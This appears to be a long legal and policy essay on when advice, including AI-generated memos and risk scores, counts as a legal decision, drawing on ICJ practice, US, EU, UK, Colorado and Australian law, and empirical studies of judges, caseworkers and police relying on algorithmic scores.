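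The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague decides disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it also answers legal questions from United Nations bodies. Its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, had both roles from the 1920s. *Lawmaking through advisory opinions*, by Oellers-Frahm, describes the argument that came first. Critics feared that governments would ask for advice to avoid judgments they would have to obey, and John Bassett Moore, one of the first judges, did not think a court should give non-binding opinions at all. In response, international bodies were allowed to ask for opinions, but individual states were not. Advice became a large part of the Permanent Court's work but did not replace litigation. The court gave 27 opinions and 29 judgments in less than twenty years, according to a speech on the ICJ's website.

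The ICJ can give judgment only on states that consent, but it can give an advisory opinion without their consent because the opinion does not bind them. In 1950 Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania objected when the UN General Assembly asked the court about their peace treaties. The court replied that its answer would have no binding force, so their refusal could not prevent it from answering. The UN body that asks for an opinion is free not to act on it, but the opinion still carries weight. The same speech describes such opinions as an "authentic statement of the law".

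States can agree in advance to give an opinion more than weight. Under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, if the UN and a member state disagree about the convention, the UN can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which both sides must accept as decisive. Two cases show how much depends on that clause:

- In 1989 the court advised that the convention protected Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian whom the UN had appointed to write a human rights report. Romania had not accepted the clause when it joined the convention, so the opinion remained advice.
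- In 1999 it advised that Param Cumaraswamy, a UN expert whom companies were suing for defamation in Malaysia, was immune from the lawsuits. Malaysia had joined without any such reservation, so the opinion was decisive.

The court and the kind of procedure were the same each time. The only difference was that Malaysia had made what Hobbes called a covenant.

### When someone can challenge advice in court

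It is harder to tell whether advice binds when the law leaves the recipient free to reject it than when a treaty clause makes it binding. American courts have had to decide this because, under the Administrative Procedure Act, they generally review only "final agency action".

The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency, runs the Klamath Project, a system of dams and canals that waters farms in northern California and southern Oregon. In 1992 the Bureau told the Fish and Wildlife Service that the project might affect two endangered fish, the Lost River sucker and the shortnose sucker. The Service replied with a biological opinion, which the law requires in such cases. In it, the Service concluded that the project was likely to jeopardise the fish and proposed minimum water levels in two reservoirs. The Bureau said it would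 comply. Two irrigation districts and the operators of two ranches, who expected to get less water, sued the Service over its advice but did not sue the Bureau.

The government argued that there was nothing final to challenge, because the Bureau had no legal duty to adopt the water levels and, even if it adopted them, would still decide how to divide the water.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous court, set out two conditions for finality. The agency must have completed its decision-making process, so a tentative or interim step does not count. The action must also determine rights or obligations, or have legal consequences.

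Nobody disputed that the Service had finished its work. The opinion met the second condition because it came with a statement of the terms on which the Bureau could lawfully harm the fish. Scalia described this statement as a permit. The Bureau was "technically free" to disregard the opinion, but if it ignored the terms, it lost that protection, and anyone who knowingly harmed the fish risked a fine of up to $50,000 and a year in prison.

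Scalia also discussed the practical pressure on the Bureau. An agency that rejects a biological opinion has to explain why, usually on questions of biology that it has no expertise in, and the government admitted that agencies very rarely act against one. Scalia called this a "powerful coercive effect" and used it to show that the farmers could trace their loss to the Service and so had standing to sue. The opinion was final because it changed the Bureau's legal position, not because of this practical pressure.

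Scalia contrasted it with two reports that courts had found not to be final in earlier cases. One gave the president the results of the census, and the other recommended military bases for closure. The president had absolute discretion over the base closures and could reject the recommendations without breaking any law or losing any protection.

In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the court applied the same test to the Corps' formal findings on whether land contains federally protected waters. A finding that there are none protects the owner from government enforcement for five years. The court held that an owner could immediately challenge the opposite finding, which denies that protection.

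European judges faced a similar question when IBM, then the dominant maker of large computers, tried to stop a competition case against it. In December 1980 the European Commission, which enforces the competition rules, told IBM that it had opened proceedings and enclosed a statement of objections, which sets out what a company may have done wrong. One objection was that IBM sold software and memory together with its processors without pricing them separately. IBM asked the court to annul the statement before the Commission reached a decision, arguing that it now had to change its business practices or run a greater risk of a fine.

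The Court of Justice dismissed the action in *IBM v Commission* (1981). Like the American court, it looked at the substance of the measure and ignored its label. A company can challenge any measure with binding legal effects that bring about "a distinct change in his legal position". Where a decision takes several stages, normally only the last can be challenged. IBM might learn from the statement that it was running a real risk of a fine, but the court considered that "merely a consequence of fact".

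The judges compared the statement with another notice the Commission could send, which removed the protection from fines that companies had after reporting an agreement to the Commission. A company could challenge that notice immediately. The biological opinion in *Bennett* resembles this notice because it also determined whether somebody was exposed to penalties. The two courts largely agree on this point, and their cases came out differently because the documents had different legal effects.

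They differ more on timing. The Court of Justice thought IBM could wait, because it would have a chance to reply and to attend a hearing. If the Commission then ruled against it, IBM could challenge that ruling and raise any defect in the statement of objections. If judges stepped in earlier, they might have to decide questions on which the Commission had not yet taken a position. But in *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries* (2011), an American appeals court let insecticide manufacturers challenge a biological opinion from the Fisheries Service straight away, before the Environmental Protection Agency had decided whether to re-register their products. The court reasoned that waiting would not give them an adequate remedy.

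The two results are easier to reconcile because the Fisheries Service had finished its work and a different agency would make the decision, while the Commission was still working on its own case. The IBM judgment is consistent with this distinction because it allows a challenge to a preparatory step that has legal effects of its own and completes a separate procedure.

A model's memo on a housing benefit claim would fail both courts' tests, because it has no legal effect and is only one step in the council's process. Making the claimant wait for the refusal letter is reasonable if she can then challenge the memo too, as IBM could have challenged the statement of objections. But IBM had the Commission's case in writing and more than eight months to answer it, whereas the claimant may not know the memo exists.

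### How far software can follow the same routes

Advice has become binding in two ways in these cases. Sometimes a rule gave it force in advance, as the Law of Citations and the 1946 convention did. In other cases, the recipient could reject it in theory, but the consequences would be too serious. The biological opinion combined the two, because a statute created most of the consequences of rejecting it.

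A rule can make advice binding even when the adviser holds no office, as is the case with software. The five Roman jurists whom judges had to follow in 426 had all been dead for more than a century and a half, so judges could not question them and emperors could not discipline them for a bad answer. A legislature could likewise require councils to pay whatever figure a program produces. The figure would bind because of the statute, and would stop binding if the legislature repealed it. A council could not usually do the same on its own authority, because English public law generally prevents a body with discretion from committing itself in advance to someone else's answer.

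Whether such a rule would be wise depends on the question being decided. Hobbes thought that where "infallible rules" exist, as geometry provides for building, someone who knows the rule gives better advice than someone with any amount of experience. Such rules exist for working out a weekly award from an agreed income and a published formula, and anyone can check the result. No formula settles whether two people in one house are living as a couple, so a statute that made a program's answer to that question binding would take away the officer's judgement where it is most useful.

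Taking a vote among programs would not remove the difficulty. A council might run five models on the same file and issue the majority answer, much as a judge followed the majority of five jurists under the Law of Citations. But models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes, so three matching answers could be worth little more than one. The Roman judge could at least read the jurists' reasoning, in books that did not change.

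Practical pressure carries over to software more easily, because no legislature has to act. If a manager lets officers accept the memo with one click but requires a written justification for departing from it, they face a smaller version of the burden on an agency that rejects a biological opinion. An officer may know little about how the model works, just as the Bureau knew little about fish. Her manager may blame her if she overrides the memo and is wrong, but if she follows it she can point to the software. A large red "high risk" label adds pressure without adding a reason, much like what Hobbes called exhortation. The supplier or manager who chose the label may have an interest to serve, though the software has none of its own.

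The law handles this pressure less well. Statutes imposed the Bureau's burdens for rejecting advice, so a court could identify them and let the farmers sue. The officer's burdens come from her workload, her targets and the design of her screen. Under *IBM* these would be consequences of fact, however strongly they affected her. A council can therefore make a model's advice very hard for its officers to reject without giving claimants anything new to challenge. However, in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the Court of Justice gave heavy reliance more weight under data protection law.

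## Legal tests for when an AI output counts as the decision

IBM lost its 1981 case because the pressure on it was practical rather than legal. In 2023, the same court held that calculating a credit score could itself be a decision, largely because of how banks used the score. Since then, Britain, California and Colorado have written their own tests, and the EU has added another for AI systems. The British and Californian tests depend on what the human did, Colorado's on whether the output affected the outcome, and the EU AI Act's mainly on what the software is for. The same housing memo can therefore count as advice under one law and trigger legal duties under another.

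### Credit scores under Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading case is the SCHUFA judgment (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023) of the Court of Justice of the EU.

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders predictions about whether people will repay their debts. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes that each person will behave as their group has. A lender turned down a woman, identified as OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld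 the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

Any supplier of advisory software could make the same defence. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

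The judges found three conditions in Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. They applied these conditions to the score. If they had applied them only to the lender's refusal, an employee's signature on the refusal might have taken the case outside Article 22.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The score easily met the second condition because a computer had produced it by *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their economic situation. For the third, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

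The court concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a third party "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A bank employee's signature doesn't change this unless she also relies less on the score.

The court gave a practical reason for not treating the score as a mere preparatory step. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring. The bank might have to explain, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score, so OQ would have had no way to get the explanation she was entitled to. Unlike IBM, OQ could not effectively wait and challenge the score along with the final decision, because the bank did not have the information she needed.

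A score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The court called this a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute on scoring authorised what SCHUFA did, and noted that the Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts.

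A council in an EU country would usually need the second exception, which requires legislation that authorises the automated decision and protects the claimant. The council has no contract with a benefit claimant, and consent means little from someone who cannot pay her rent without the money.

The judgment leaves the threshold vague. In one paragraph the court refers to a score that plays "a determining role", which sounds like a stricter test than whether a bank draws strongly on the score. The court gives no percentage or method of measurement. The Wiesbaden finding also concerned only low scores. A bank might refuse all applicants with low scores but carefully examine all those with high ones. The score would then look like a decision for the first group and advice for the second.

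It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends beyond credit agencies. The court was concerned about a gap that arises when three parties are involved and the one that decides lacks the relevant information. The gap is smaller for a council that runs its own model, because it has the memo, the file and the power to decide. However, according to DataGuidance, Hamburg's data protection commissioner said on the day of the judgment that organisations often use AI systems to prepare decisions, as they use credit agencies, and that the ruling could cover the systems' suggestions if they play a significant role. The commissioner's opinion does not bind any court, and "significant" is a lower bar than "determining".

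### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's stated aim of making clear that solely automated decisions "are allowed when specific conditions are met". The current Article 22 starts instead from a right not to be subject to such decisions. The conditions might be much the same either way, but the court in SCHUFA relied on the current structure when it found that the article prohibits these decisions in principle, and a text that starts from permission would weaken that argument.

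The Commission also wanted to settle when automation is "necessary" for a contract. Suppose an online lender approves small loans by computer. On a strict reading, the automation is unnecessary because an employee could assess each application. Under the proposal, that possibility would not prevent the lender from automating the decision. If several automated methods worked equally well, the lender should use the least intrusive one.

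Member states resisted the first change but came to accept the second. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure from an early draft by the Council, which represents national governments. In April the Council's presidency reintroduced an amendment in a milder form. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a text that keeps the right, the prohibition and the three exceptions, and puts the point about contracts in a recital. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but lack the force of its articles. The Council's draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), contains a similar recital.

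EU governments agreed their common position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks can start once the European Parliament has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), which Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) puts in February. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree on a text.

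The recital would help online lenders and insurers far more than public bodies, which seldom decide about people under a contract. It would not change what counts as a decision, so the SCHUFA ruling would still apply to credit agencies. A credit agency would also struggle to use the contract exception, because the loan contract is between the applicant and the bank.

### Human involvement in Britain and California

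The British safeguards in force since 5 February 2026 come from Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which replaced its Article 22. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human ..." in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The safeguards apply only if the decision is also significant.

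Crossing the threshold has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU, because British law now allows most automated decisions if the organisation provides the safeguards. Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as information about health. If a significant decision rests even partly on such data, an organisation may fully automate it only with explicit consent, or with both a contractual or legal basis and a substantial public interest. This rule can apply to housing benefit, because a claimant's disability can affect what she receives. If an officer stops reading the memos in such cases, the council may be making decisions that it has no power to automate.

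The law does not define how much involvement is meaningful. The regulator's draft guidance helps, but ministers could override it. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement. A government that wanted to protect a large benefits system from challenge could therefore use regulations to classify the officer's involvement as meaningful without changing what she does.

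British courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it, because it came after the Brexit transition ended. The British wording also fits the judgment's reasoning less well, because it focuses on the human role in the decision. If a bank employee seriously considers a credit score, the bank's decision is not automated, and the credit agency can say that it made no decision. If she does not, the bank must provide the safeguards but may not know how the agency calculated the score. The gap that worried the Court of Justice could therefore reappear in Britain.

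California reached a similar test by narrowing a broader one. Early drafts from its privacy regulator covered technology that substantially helped a human to decide, including output that served as a key factor. The final regulations, which the state approved in September 2025, cover only technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

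- know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision;
- review and analyse the output along with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

This is more precise than the British statute, although it sets no minimum time for the review. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. They must tell people about it beforehand and, with exceptions, let them opt out. The rules cover decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and healthcare. They apply to businesses but not public agencies, so they could cover a private landlord in California who screens tenants by software, but not a county welfare office.

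A test based on human involvement can give different results for people in the same queue. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20 applications. She is involved in those 20 decisions. If she rejects the other 480 without looking at them, the software has in substance rejected them, and both the British and Californian rules should apply. The employer could truthfully say that a human reviews every shortlisted candidate, but that statement would cover only the 20 people who need the protection least.

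### Preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before they affect anyone. It treats systems as high-risk if they are intended for certain listed purposes, such as evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. A high-risk system needs risk management, records and human oversight, among other things.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decision-making. The exemption is available for four kinds of task. The system may:

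- carry out a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or detecting duplicate applications;
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a letter;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing, searching or translating a file.

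The Act's recitals give examples of preparatory tasks, which involve getting material ready for a person to assess. An AI that writes a memo recommending refusal has already done much of the assessment, because it has applied the rules to the claimant and proposed an answer. The memo is preparatory in the everyday sense, since the officer still has to decide, but it goes further than the recitals' examples.

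The memo's position is even harder to defend because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is narrow or preparatory. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated evaluation of someone's economic situation, behaviour, location or movements. A model that assesses from a claimant's file whether she has moved, or whether she can afford her rent, is probably profiling her. The exemption for preparatory tasks is therefore much less useful for benefit decisions than it first appears. It is more likely to cover a tool that translates a tenancy agreement than one that works out what the agreement means for the claimant.

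The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission issued a draft in 2026. Even final guidelines would not bind the courts, but suppliers are likely to rely on them because they make the first judgement about their own products. A supplier that considers a listed system exempt must document why. EU lawmakers have postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, so the classification has few immediate consequences for a council buying such a system.

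The AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR apply at different stages. A court applying Article 22 examines how an organisation reached a decision about a particular person. Under the AI Act, a supplier can classify a system by its intended purpose before there is any claimant. How carefully an officer checks the system's memos does not by itself change that classification. For example, an exempt translation tool does not become high-risk merely because the officer checks none of its output.

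### Colorado's "materially influence" test

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates automated decision-making technology that an organisation uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The technology's output must meet two conditions. First, it must be "a non-de minimis factor that is used in making a consequential decision", meaning a factor large enough to matter. Second, it must affect the outcome by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying or "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". The definition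 excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses".

Consequential decisions include those about jobs, homes, loans, insurance, healthcare, education and public benefits, and they cover eligibility and renewal. However, the duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", so it is somewhat unclear whether they apply to a public agency that runs its own benefits system.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the earlier law covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, which was probably a higher threshold. The new law may therefore apply to more uses of software, although Davis Wright Tremaine calls it narrower. Both descriptions can be right, because the new law's threshold is lower but its duties are mostly to tell people that the technology was involved, keep records and give people some recourse after a bad outcome.

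Three versions of the housing memo show where the line falls:

- *Dates and rent only.* The program copies the dates and the rent from a tenancy agreement into a table. The law excludes tools that summarise or organise information for human review if they produce no recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome.
- *A recommendation.* The program adds that the council should refuse the claim. If the officer gives this more than trivial weight and it affects the result, the law applies.
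- *A warning.* The program does not recommend anything but marks the file "possible undeclared partner". This is an inference about the claimant, so the law applies if the warning affects what the officer decides.

The second part of the definition is open to interpretation. An officer might say she would have refused the claim anyway, so the memo did not affect the outcome. If that answer were enough, an organisation could avoid the law by having staff give it in every case, and it would be hard to disprove. The list in the statute supports a broader reading, under which the law normally applies if the officer used the recommendation. The attorney general must adopt rules on notices and human review by 1 January 2027, and these may show which reading the state prefers.

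Colorado also defines meaningful human review. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, understand the main factors behind the output and not "default to the system output". In Britain, review of roughly this kind takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions, so a council whose officer reviews the output carefully is not bound by their safeguards. In Colorado, a person can request this review after an adverse decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable", but careful review does not exempt a company from the law.

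### An Australian letter that was not a decision

The laws above mostly protect people from decisions in which software has too large a part. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), by contrast, a taxpayer wanted a computer-generated letter to count as a decision, and the tax office said that it did not.

Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office tax and interest, and had asked it to waive the interest. In December 2014 the office sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by the end of January 2015. According to the letter, this figure included the interest. He paid on time. The office later told him that he still owed interest, because nobody had decided to waive it. An official had entered some details into a computer template, which had produced wording the official did not intend.

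Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They reasoned that a decision normally requires somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter was an outward expression, but the official had never considered whether to waive the interest and so had reached no conclusion. The two judges thought the facts were unusual and did not expect their ruling to cause widespread uncertainty.

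Justice Duncan Kerr disagreed. He pointed out that Australian agencies already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, often with no human involved until somebody asked for a review, and he reasoned that the legal idea of a decision could not stay fixed as this happened. He would have asked whether the letter, viewed from the outside and in its circumstances, appeared to be a decision. He also thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could issue something in the form of a decision and later disown it because of what they had been thinking.

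The majority was reasonably concerned that if every faulty template bound the state, a typing error could cost it a large sum that nobody had authorised it to give up. But their rule puts the risk of the error on the person who can do least about it. Mr Pintarich could not see what the official had been thinking, and he had arranged his payment around a letter on the tax office's paper. Kerr's approach is also easier to apply to modern systems. Taken literally, the majority's approach would mean that a fully automated letter is never a decision, which is why some Australian statutes provide that a computer's decision counts as the decision of the responsible official.

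### The housing benefit memo under each test

The table applies the tests to the council's memo at three levels of human review. In this example, the memo evaluates the claimant's circumstances and recommends refusal. The table treats each law as covering the council, although only the British one does.

| Test | The system sends the refusal with no officer involved | An officer signs without checking | An officer checks the tenancy and could have said no |
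|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 and SCHUFA | Automated decision | Probably an automated decision, because the officer draws strongly on the memo | Probably not, but arguable if she almost always follows the memo |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Automated decision | Automated decision | Not an automated decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | High-risk system | High-risk system | High-risk system |
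| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Covered | Covered | Covered if the memo affected the outcome |
| California's regulations | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| *Pintarich* majority | Probably no decision, unless a statute says otherwise | Doubtful | A decision |

The laws differ most on the careful officer. Britain and California treat her work as the protection the claimant needs, so in her case they add no safeguards for automated decisions. Colorado and the AI Act regulate the memo anyway. Each approach has a good argument for it. If the officer forms her own view, the claimant has had a human decision and has an ordinary right of appeal. But the memo may still have shaped that view, for example by directing the officer's attention to one tenancy rather than another. The claimant cannot challenge that influence unless somebody tells her about the memo.

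SCHUFA is hardest to apply to the same officer. Suppose she checks every file and agrees with the memo 98 times out of 100 because the model is accurate. The Court of Justice gave weight to the fact that refusal followed in almost all cases where the software pointed to it. By that measure she draws strongly on the memo, yet under the British test she is meaningfully involved. A high rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether the model is good or the officer is inattentive, so a court would need to know what she looked at and whether she would have noticed a mistake.

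The data protection laws give a claimant more protection when less human thought is involved, but under the majority's rule in *Pintarich*, less human thought makes it less likely that there is a decision at all. Mr Pintarich lost a favourable outcome as a result. A benefit claimant who received an automated refusal might be told that her claim was still undecided, which would keep it open but could leave her with nothing to appeal against while her rent went unpaid.

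The claimant would receive the same letter in all three columns. Under British law, her right to the safeguards depends on whether an officer spent twenty minutes on her file or two seconds, but she cannot tell this from the letter. A test based on the software's purpose or on the presence of a recommendation is easier to check, because a supplier's documents or a copy of the memo would provide much of the evidence.

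### How organisations can avoid each test

The easiest way to avoid the British and Californian rules on automated decisions is to add a human reviewer. A council can give an officer authority on paper to reject any AI memo and record her name on every decision. If she has 200 memos to approve each day, she will rarely use that authority, but an outsider would need internal records to prove it. California also requires the reviewer to analyse other relevant information, so a nominal review is harder to defend there than under Britain's test of "meaningful human involvement".

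Adding a person achieves much less in Colorado, so an organisation would do better to change the output, for example by deleting the recommendation and calling the rest a summary. This may be an improvement, since the officer has to reach her own conclusion. But a summary can influence her as strongly as a recommendation if it describes the claimant's first tenancy in detail and omits the second. The exclusion should not apply if the summary contains an inference that materially influences the outcome, but this is much harder to show for an omission than for a printed score.

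Colorado's law also excludes activities relating to technology used for fraud prevention. A system that holds up benefit claims because they look suspicious might therefore fall outside the law, even though the claimant loses access to her money just as she would after a refusal. This creates an incentive to describe eligibility checks as fraud checks, and a check that flags an honest mistake about a change of address could be described as either.

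Under the AI Act, the description of the product matters most. A supplier can market its software as a tool for organising files and leave customers to discover that it also assesses those files. The Act's rules partly address this. The profiling rule applies whatever the supplier calls the task, and authorities can fine a supplier that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. A council that uses a general-purpose chatbot to assess eligibility can become responsible as the provider of a high-risk system. The supplier assesses its own system first, and these rules work only if somebody checks.

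A bank could try to avoid the SCHUFA ruling by buying scores from three agencies and refusing applicants whose average was too low. No single agency's score would then determine the result, although software would determine it as fully as before. The bank's refusal could still be an automated decision if nobody there considered the application, but the bank would again be the only party with a duty to explain scores that it did not calculate. The court's concern about gaps in protection is a good reason to consider the three scores together, though the court has not yet had to decide such a case.

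## Whether officials who receive AI advice still decide

British and Californian law treat a decision differently if a person was genuinely involved in making it. Whether someone was is a factual question, which researchers have studied among judges, social workers and police officers. Their findings vary widely. Bail judges in one American city rejected more than half of an algorithm's recommendations to detain people, while Spanish police accept the risk scores they receive about 95% of the time.

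Even accurate AI advice does little good if officials ignore it. But when they follow it without checking, the advice becomes the decision, and the person it concerns does not get the human judgement that the law assumes she gets.

### Judges who receive risk scores

Judges in many American courts receive a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on these scores, most of it published between 2010 and 2025. They concluded that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing, that judges often override them, and that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Their search was not exhaustive, and nearly all the studies come from the United States. Most of the tools are fairly simple statistical formulas, so the findings may not hold for newer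 AI.

The review gives particular weight to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* At a first hearing there, a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment turns the person's age and criminal history into risk scores, and a set of rules turns those scores into a recommendation. The researchers had a recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in only about half, chosen at random.

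| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge gave a signature bond when the formula recommended it | 85% | 89% |

The judge agreed with about 70% of the recommendations without seeing them. Seeing them raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. If the researchers had looked only at the cases in the right-hand column, they might have concluded that the judge was following the formula three times out of four, when most of that agreement would have happened anyway. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the rate at which judges followed the advice as 70%, but the trial's own counts put it at 75.5%.)

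The advice did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the formula in every case would have been worse than leaving the judge alone, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have reoffended. The trial has a serious limitation, though. An earlier analysis of it covered a single judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*

Judges overrode the advice more selectively in the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They rejected 18% of recommendations overall, but about 12% of those to release a defendant and over half of those to detain one. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the algorithm's advice switched from release to detention, which shows that judges did pay attention to it.

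To find out whether the overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how many people would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen which 80% to release. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, but the researchers could estimate it because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random and some judges released many more people than others.

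The study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of a different defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently by making better use of information it did not have.

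The judges in this city still made the decisions, since they had authority to reject the advice and often did. But a legal test of human involvement checks only whether someone exercised judgement, so a judge who overrides the advice at random could pass it while making defendants and the public worse off.

Older evidence on sentencing shows a similar pattern. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a scheme that began in Virginia in 2003. They found that judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and that public safety did not detectably improve. Judges tended to be more lenient than the advice when factors such as age or employment counted in a defendant's favour, probably because they had aims that the score left out. Black defendants received longer sentences than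 the advice implied, which is harder to defend. In an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this decline should reassure lawyers who worry about *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. It is some reassurance about judges, who are used to being the final authority in their own courtrooms, but less about junior officials who answer to a manager and have a queue of cases to get through.

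### Caseworkers and police officers

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 to help its child welfare hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding wrong data into the model, so staff had seen wrong scores in some cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether staff could spot errors.

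To some extent, staff could. They were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even at the top of the scale, where declining to investigate required a supervisor's approval. Most of the errors were small, so the study doesn't establish how staff would handle a badly wrong score. But they evidently considered more than the score, because they also had the caller's account and the family's records.

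Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar score in another American county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, they could look up a score predicting whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73% of these decisions and were free to ignore it.

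Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams chose different families to investigate, but did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score prompted them to look at what had recently changed in a family with a long history. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills also estimated how the algorithm would have done if it had chosen alone, and concluded that the teams with the score would probably have done better.

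The score therefore influenced the teams' decisions but did not replace them. An auditor who measured only how often the teams followed the score would have missed most of its benefit, which came partly from directing their attention to other evidence.

The bail judges and the child protection teams worked in different conditions, which may explain why their results differ. The bail judges usually decided alone, from a written report, before the hearing. The social workers had a fresh allegation that was not in the algorithm's data, and they could debate the case with colleagues.

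Spain's VioGén system is the most worrying case. When a woman reports domestic violence, police ask her a set of questions, and software turns her answers into a risk level that helps determine her protection. Officers are trained to overrule the software when the evidence warrants it, but they accept its scores about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), which carries a New York Times report.

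Some of these scores badly underestimated the risk. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review examined 98 of these killings. The Star's *an algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that 55 of those 98 women had been scored as negligible or low risk.

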